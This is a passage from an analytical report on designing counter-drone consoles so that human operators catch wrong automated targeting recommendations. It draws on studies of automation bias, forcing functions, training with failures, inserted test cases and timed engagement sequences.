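where, as before, M is the harm from leaving a hostile drone alone and F the harm from attacking a harmless object. The chance that the effector works affects both sides equally. If p is 95 per cent, engaging is the better default unless F is more than 19 times M. If p is 80 per cent, the limit is 4 times. A unit could therefore use veto mode for small objects in closed airspace and consent mode wherever a crewed aircraft might appear. The objection is that operators would have to remember which mode applies to which track, and an operator who expects the system to wait may find that it has already fired.

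### Identifying the object before seeing the recommendation

A console could point the camera at each new track and hide the software's label and recommended weapon until the operator has pressed "hostile", "friendly" or "unsure". Psychologists call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can accept a quick answer.

An online experiment with 199 American adults tested three such steps on a task about food. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI program gave advice, but it misread the picture in a quarter of the questions. In some versions, the advice and the reasons for it appeared immediately. In others, participants had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it or click to request it. Another version had no AI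 program.

| Measure | Advice at once | Advice after an extra step | No program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program wrong, participant picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Program wrong, participant picked the program's ingredient | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| All questions, participant picked the right ingredient | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The extra steps helped people catch the program's errors, but on the questions it got wrong they still did much worse than people who had never seen the wrong advice. Over all questions the extra steps made no significant difference. Judging from the totals, when the program was right, participants picked the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with immediate advice and about 67 per cent with an extra step. The extra steps apparently led them to reject more bad advice but also more good advice. At a counter-drone console, that would mean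 attacking fewer friendly aircraft and letting more hostile drones through.

The three kinds of extra step did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works best. Answering first is the most practical for air defence, though, because a 30-second wait is longer than the operator's whole decision time. A first identification might take the 5 or 6 seconds that people need to compare two faces. Most of that time needn't delay the decision, because the operator can look at the camera picture while the software is still classifying the track.

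Participants caught the most errors with the interface versions they liked and trusted least. A buyer who asks soldiers which screen they prefer could easily choose the one on which they catch the fewest wrong recommendations. The extra steps mainly helped participants who enjoy effortful thinking.

Even when the label is hidden, the software has already suggested a threat by sounding an alarm and choosing which object to put on the camera. An operator who presses "friendly" may also stick to that answer when the software then shows good evidence against it.

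### Reasons, confidence and the age of the data

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from an aid that was sometimes wrong. They could check its advice with a calculator but lost money each time they did. Showing them more of the aid's reasoning did not make their decisions more accurate, although designers often hope it will help operators spot mistakes. It also led participants to use the calculator less and to stop taking extra time over high-risk decisions.

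Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit because participants decided just as well with less effort. The saved effort would help an operator facing five drones. But a buyer who paid for a display of reasons so that operators would catch more wrong recommendations would not get that improvement.

An explanation based on bad data, such as a missing transponder reply, misleads the operator in the same way as the recommendation. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's online study, viewers understood 62.5 per cent of the situation when a single drone had judged its surroundings correctly, and 23 per cent when it had not. The researchers conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Every video contained some explanation, though, so the comparison shows that people believed wrong explanations but not whether they would have been warier without any.

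Long explanations also take time to read. When two drones reported events at the same time, 64 per cent of viewers understood both events if a short label appeared next to each drone on the map, compared with 48 per cent if a box gave the details. The gap could be due to chance, because the 78 viewers were spread over five videos. In an earlier trial of the display, however, 83 per cent of students could not follow all the events that happened at once.

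*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of engaging with it, and it reports settings in which explanations reduced overreliance. If that is right, an explanation should help most when checking it is easier than solving the problem without it. For example, an operator can check "Not on the flight list" in a second or two if the list is beside it, but can't check "Flight pattern matches attack profile" in the time available.

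Students in the vehicle experiment accepted more recommendations, both right and wrong, when these came with a stated confidence. Showing a percentage when the program was unsure made no significant difference in the meal experiment. Neither result suggests that a number beside the recommended weapon would help an operator tell which recommendations are wrong.

The age of the data could matter more, because a friendly position is useful only while it is current. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had people play infantry soldiers in a simulation, with a handheld map of friendly positions. In the first experiment, 24 participants shot at friends significantly less often with the map than with no aid. In the second, with another 24, the map sometimes lagged 10 seconds behind. When it did, participants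 hit about as many enemies but shot at significantly more friends, and telling them about the lag made no difference.

So a small "10 s old" label beside a track would probably not be enough. Participants who knew about the lag would still have had to work out where each friend could have moved, and the display could do that for them. A quadcopter that flies at 20 m/s may be up to 200 metres from a position reported 10 seconds ago. The console could draw a circle that grows by 20 metres every second and stop the software from labelling any object inside it as hostile without the operator's agreement. This takes the operator no time. But after a minute without a report, the circle would have a radius of 1,200 metres, and a hostile drone could hide in it.

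### Several effectors, and an extra step for a few

Software could offer two or three weapons in order of preference instead of one. Cummings's controllers chose less accurately when software gave them a single wrong recommendation than when it left them more of the comparison, which suggests that a ranked list would help operators choose a weapon. In the meal experiment, however, the program always listed four replacements, and when it had misread the picture, all four replaced the wrong ingredient. If counter-drone software mistook a friendly quadcopter for a hostile one, a jammer, a gun and an interceptor would likewise all be wrong choices, so the list would have to include "hold fire" as an entry like the others.

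Choosing from a list takes longer. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, timed 25 military students making decisions after an interruption while commanding a simulated convoy. The median time was 4 or 5 seconds, depending on the version of the display, when only one action made sense, and 7 to 11 seconds when participants had to find the best of several. An operator with 25 seconds to decide probably has time to choose from a list, but 5 seconds is too short.

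Extra steps could also be limited to the engagements that most need them. Loft and colleagues found that participants checked more, and rejected more of the wrong advice, when a decision carried a high financial risk. People may therefore slow down by themselves when they know the stakes are high, and a console can make this clear by marking a hard kill over occupied ground. Participants also reported a higher workload for the high-risk decisions.

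Doubtful tracks are the other obvious candidates for closer review. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang redesigned their display to show a detailed explanation only when the drone's confidence was low. This saves the operator's attention, but it fails when the software gives a wrong result with high confidence. In one of their videos, a drone reported mist that wasn't there with high confidence, so the display left out the detailed explanation.

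Checking only the recommendations that the software marks as doubtful saves time but can miss errors. Suppose that 5 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and that the software marks 20 as doubtful, including 3 of the wrong ones. Suppose also that a proper check takes the operator 8 seconds and catches three in five wrong recommendations. Checking all 100 would take 800 seconds and catch 3 wrong recommendations on average. Checking only the doubtful ones would take 160 seconds and catch an average of 1.8. That is 60 per cent as many in a fifth of the time, but two wrong recommendations would never be checked.

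The extra step should also show the operator something new. An "Are you sure?" box adds a second press, and after a few weeks the operator will probably make both presses as one movement. Enlarging the camera picture or showing what lies under the drone at least gives the operator some evidence.

### A countdown to the last useful moment

The console could show a countdown of the time left to decide. Each effector has its own deadline, so the operator could wait 7 seconds longer to approve a jammer that acts in 3 seconds than a gun that needs 10.

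A countdown might help operators who hurry unnecessarily, like the online workers who judged hotel reviews and left a third of their time unused. It might equally make them hurry more. The pathologists accepted wrong advice just as often with a visible countdown as without one, but the experimenters used it to create pressure, not to show them how much time they had.

The time is also less free than the countdown suggests. An operator who decides early leaves room for a second or third attempt. In the 25-second example, 35 seconds remain after classification and each attempt takes 10, which gives these figures if every attempt has an independent 70 per cent chance of success:

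| Time spent judging | Attempts that still fit | Chance of stopping the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 s | 3 | 97% |
| Over 5 and up to 15 s | 2 | 91% |
| Over 15 and up to 25 s | 1 | 70% |

A single countdown to zero would encourage operators to let their spare attempts run out without noticing. A countdown with marks at 5 and 15 seconds would be better. The attempts are often not independent, since a jammer that fails against a drone on a fibre-optic cable will fail again. In that case an early first attempt is even more useful, because it leaves time to switch to the gun.

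### Training with failures

Letting operators experience a software failure works better than only telling them that the software can fail, at least for some errors. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and later excluded one who hadn't followed the instructions. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. All the students heard that the aid might fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

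During the 100-minute test, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then overlooked the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80 per cent missed that fault too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures. When the aid later overlooked another fault, the two groups did about equally well, presumably because the warned group had learned the same lesson from the first failure.

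For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74 per cent of the students carried out the wrong repair, and the two groups did not differ. Experiencing missed faults had made students watch the system more closely when the aid was silent, but it had not made them check the aid's diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by the same team, in which students who had received wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly but paid no more attention while the aid was silent.

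A counter-drone course would therefore need a separate exercise for each kind of error. Crews should see the software miss a drone, label a friendly drone as hostile, and recommend a jammer against a drone that has no radio link. The training adds no time to an engagement, although the spacecraft students needed two four-hour sessions to learn and complete their task.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions can't prevent it. The spacecraft experiment is consistent with this, since nearly three-quarters of its participants followed the wrong diagnosis. The experiment also trained and tested them in the same session, whereas a crew may have forgotten the lesson after six months of correct recommendations.

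### Inserted false recommendations

Airports reinforce a similar lesson during live screening. Software occasionally inserts a stored image of a bomb or another forbidden item into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells screeners if they missed it. Screeners therefore see targets often enough to keep expecting them, and supervisors can measure their performance.

A counter-drone version would insert a wrong recommendation, for example to attack a simulated friendly quadcopter, and block the effector. The operator would learn at once whether approving it had been a mistake. With two tests per watch, it would take two watches to collect the four cases needed to tell the earlier operators A and B apart. Estimating one person's wrong-approval rate takes far more tests. If an operator approves 8 of 20 inserted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20 and 60 per cent, so a commander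 should be slow to discipline anybody over a few tests.

Baggage screeners can sometimes tell that a threat image has been inserted as a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some inserted images look artificial, which could make the method less effective. A simulated drone would have to look right on the radar, the camera and the radio sensor at the same time, which is harder than adding a knife to an X-ray image of a suitcase. Operators who can recognise the tests will do well on them and may go on approving every other recommendation.

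Convincing test recommendations can make operators too quick to reject real ones. Suppose that 1 in 100 real recommendations is wrong and the unit inserts 4 wrong ones for every 100 real ones. For the operator, the odds that a recommendation is right fall from 99:1 to about 20:1. An operator who adapts to these odds will reject recommendations on evidence five times weaker than the real error rate justifies, and some hostile drones will get through. Knowing the real rate doesn't fully solve this, because the operator can't tell which recommendations are real.

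Putting false tracks on the display of a live weapon is also dangerous, because the operator may dismiss a real attack as a test or be busy with a test when an attack starts. The software could insert tests only when the sky is clear and remove them as soon as a real track appears, but operators would then never practise under a heavy workload, which is the practice they need most. They could do that more safely in a simulator.

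### Recording what the operator looked at

A console that records which pictures the operator opened can show that an approval came without a check. The spacecraft simulation tracked checks by hiding each reading until a student clicked on it, then showing it for 10 seconds. Over the first nine faults, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 per cent of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, while those who later followed it had opened 49 per cent.

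But about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. A log of clicks can therefore show that someone skipped a check, but not that they checked carefully. If crews learn that supervisors count clicks, they may open the camera picture without looking at it. Having to click to see evidence also takes time that an operator under attack doesn't have.

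Eye tracking can detect whether operators have looked at something without making them click. In the convoy experiment, Jei and colleagues placed an eye tracker in front of the main map. If a participant hadn't looked at a critical change, such as the loss of a drone, within 3 seconds, the display added a message or a flashing box. Participants scored higher with these cues than without them, but only if they had done the run without cues first, so practice may explain part of the gain. In interviews, 88 per cent said they hadn't noticed the cues.

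The score combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late strikes. It didn't measure whether people were more likely to catch a wrong recommendation. On a counter-drone console, the same device could flash the camera picture if the operator reached for the approve button without having looked at it. A 3-second delay before the cue would be acceptable if the operator had 25 seconds to decide, but it would take up most of a 5-second decision. The equipment failed to calibrate properly for two of the 25 participants in a laboratory, and it would probably work less well for a soldier wearing goggles in a moving vehicle.

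### One click or deliberate friction

Most of the designs above slow the operator down, but Anduril promises engagement in seconds, trials reward quick kills, and the Navy's laser team planned a "fast accept" option. The retry figures indicate how large this conflict is.

Suppose operators A and B, with the same error rates as before, each handle 95 hostile drones and 5 friendly aircraft that the software has mislabelled. Each attempt to stop an object works 70 per cent of the time. A decides within 5 seconds, which leaves time for three attempts at each object, while B checks for up to 15 seconds, which leaves time for two.

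| Operator | Hostile drones that get through | Friendly aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| A approves everything quickly | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| B checks first | 12.0 | 1.8 |

Compared with A, B saves about three more friendly aircraft but lets about nine more hostile drones through. B is therefore the better operator only if losing a friendly aircraft is more than about three times as bad as letting a drone through. When the calculation ignored time, that threshold was 1.27 times. A force defending a barracks where cheap quadcopters fly overhead might reasonably prefer A, but a force near an airport should not.

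The software can reduce the conflict by doing more while the operator is thinking. If aiming takes 6 of the gun's 10 seconds and the gun aims during the check, the operator can judge for 11 seconds instead of 5 and still have three attempts. Some commanders won't want a loaded gun pointed at an object that nobody has identified, and they could allow early aiming only for effectors that do no harm while they aim.

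The console can also make checking easier instead of making approval harder. Participants in the vehicle experiment who had to pay for each check had a reason to skip it, and an operator who has to search three menus for the camera picture has a similar reason, because the search takes time. If the console shows the picture next to the track from the moment the software detects it, the operator can look properly and then approve with one press. A single click is a bad design mainly when nothing on the screen has given the operator a reason not to press.

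Approving and rejecting should take the same effort, or a tired crew will tend to choose the easier one. Buttons for "friendly", "not now" and "other weapon" would let the operator record the reason for a rejection in one press.

### A sequence for 25 seconds

The following sequence combines the designs that seem worth the time they take. In this example, the drone flies at 50 m/s, the software needs 15 seconds to classify it, and the system is in consent mode.

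| Seconds after first track | Drone's distance | What the console does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 3,000 to 2,250 m | Points the camera at the track and draws growing circles around the last known positions of friendly drones | Looks, then presses "hostile", "friendly" or "unsure" |
| 15 to 18 | 2,250 to 2,100 m | Shows the software's identification with a few words of reason | Compares the two identifications |
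| 18 to 24 | 2,100 to 1,800 m | Shows two effectors and "hold fire", with a deadline for each effector and the ground at risk | Judges the timing and the weapon |
| 24 to 30 | 1,800 to 1,500 m | Adds evidence only if the identifications differ or the weapon is a hard kill over occupied ground | Settles the doubt, then approves or rejects |
| 30 | 1,500 m | Marks the last moment for two attempts | Can still decide |
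| 40 | 1,000 m | Marks the last moment for one attempt | Can no longer approve in time |

Suppose the object is a friendly drone whose transponder has failed. The operator sees a small shape on the camera, inside a friendly drone's circle, and presses "unsure". The software then labels the track hostile because the transponder hasn't replied. Because the operator and the software disagree, the console opens a radio channel to the unit that owns the drone. If the unit answers within 6 seconds, the operator rejects the recommendation. If it doesn't, the operator faces a hard choice between firing now and waiting up to 10 more seconds, knowing that waiting would give up the second attempt.

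If the object is instead a hostile drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, the operator presses "hostile" early, and the software also classifies it as hostile. The jammer's entry shows that the sensors have detected no radio signal. The operator chooses the gun and may finish the decision by the 24th second.

The camera is the weak point, because a small drone at 2 kilometres may be no more than a dot. The first identification would then be "unsure" nearly every time, and the crew would have to rely on the flight list and the radio call. The step times come from people answering one question in a quiet room, so a crew should expect to need more time and should test the sequence in a simulator that includes wrong recommendations.

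### A sequence for five drones at once

With five drones and one operator, the same sequence would take far too long, even with an effector for each drone. The console can help most by reducing the number of separate decisions.

At 15 seconds the software has classified all five tracks. Four of them appeared within a few seconds of each other and share a speed and a course, while the fifth comes from another direction. The console shows the four as one group and points the camera at one of them. The operator looks at it for 8 seconds and, by about the 25th second, approves engaging the whole group with one press. That leaves time for a second attempt at each of the four. The camera then turns to the fifth track. The operator looks at it for another 8 seconds and has about 7 left to approve or reject engaging it.

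The operator has made two judgments instead of five, with enough time to consider each properly. But a mistake about the group affects all four objects in it. A friendly drone flying home alongside the attackers would be in the group, and an enemy who knew the rule could send drones in behind a returning friendly patrol. The software should therefore keep any track that touches a friendly drone's circle out of the group.

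Grouping doesn't help if the five drones come from five directions. The operator can then properly assess at most three of them, and the default applies to the other two. Grouping also doesn't help if the operator gets the first track too late, as in the earlier case of detection at 1,750 metres.

### Judgments made before the attack

In that last case, no display, countdown or extra step gives the operator time to judge. An approve button would only record that the operator pressed it, and would delay the gun while they did so. Someone with time to judge therefore has to do it earlier.

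The commander can decide, for a given hour and arc of sky, whether any friendly or civilian aircraft could be there, which effectors are acceptable over the ground below, and which objects the system must never engage automatically, such as anything the size of a helicopter. The Congressional Research Service reads Directive 3000.09 as already requiring something close to this. Permission to engage automatically should expire by itself, and it should also lapse if a friendly drone takes off inside the arc or the link that reports friendly positions fails. The system would then return to consent mode.

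A judgment made beforehand can rest on a false belief, just as a hurried one can. Observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and a permission based on that belief would have exposed every returning jet to fire. Someone therefore has to check the flight list against the units flying, and again each time the permission is renewed.

A unit can test its settings before use by replaying recorded tracks and counting the friendly objects the system would have attacked. If a replay of 200 friendly flights produces no such attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. At that rate, if 50 friendly drones fly home every day, the system could attack one every day or two.
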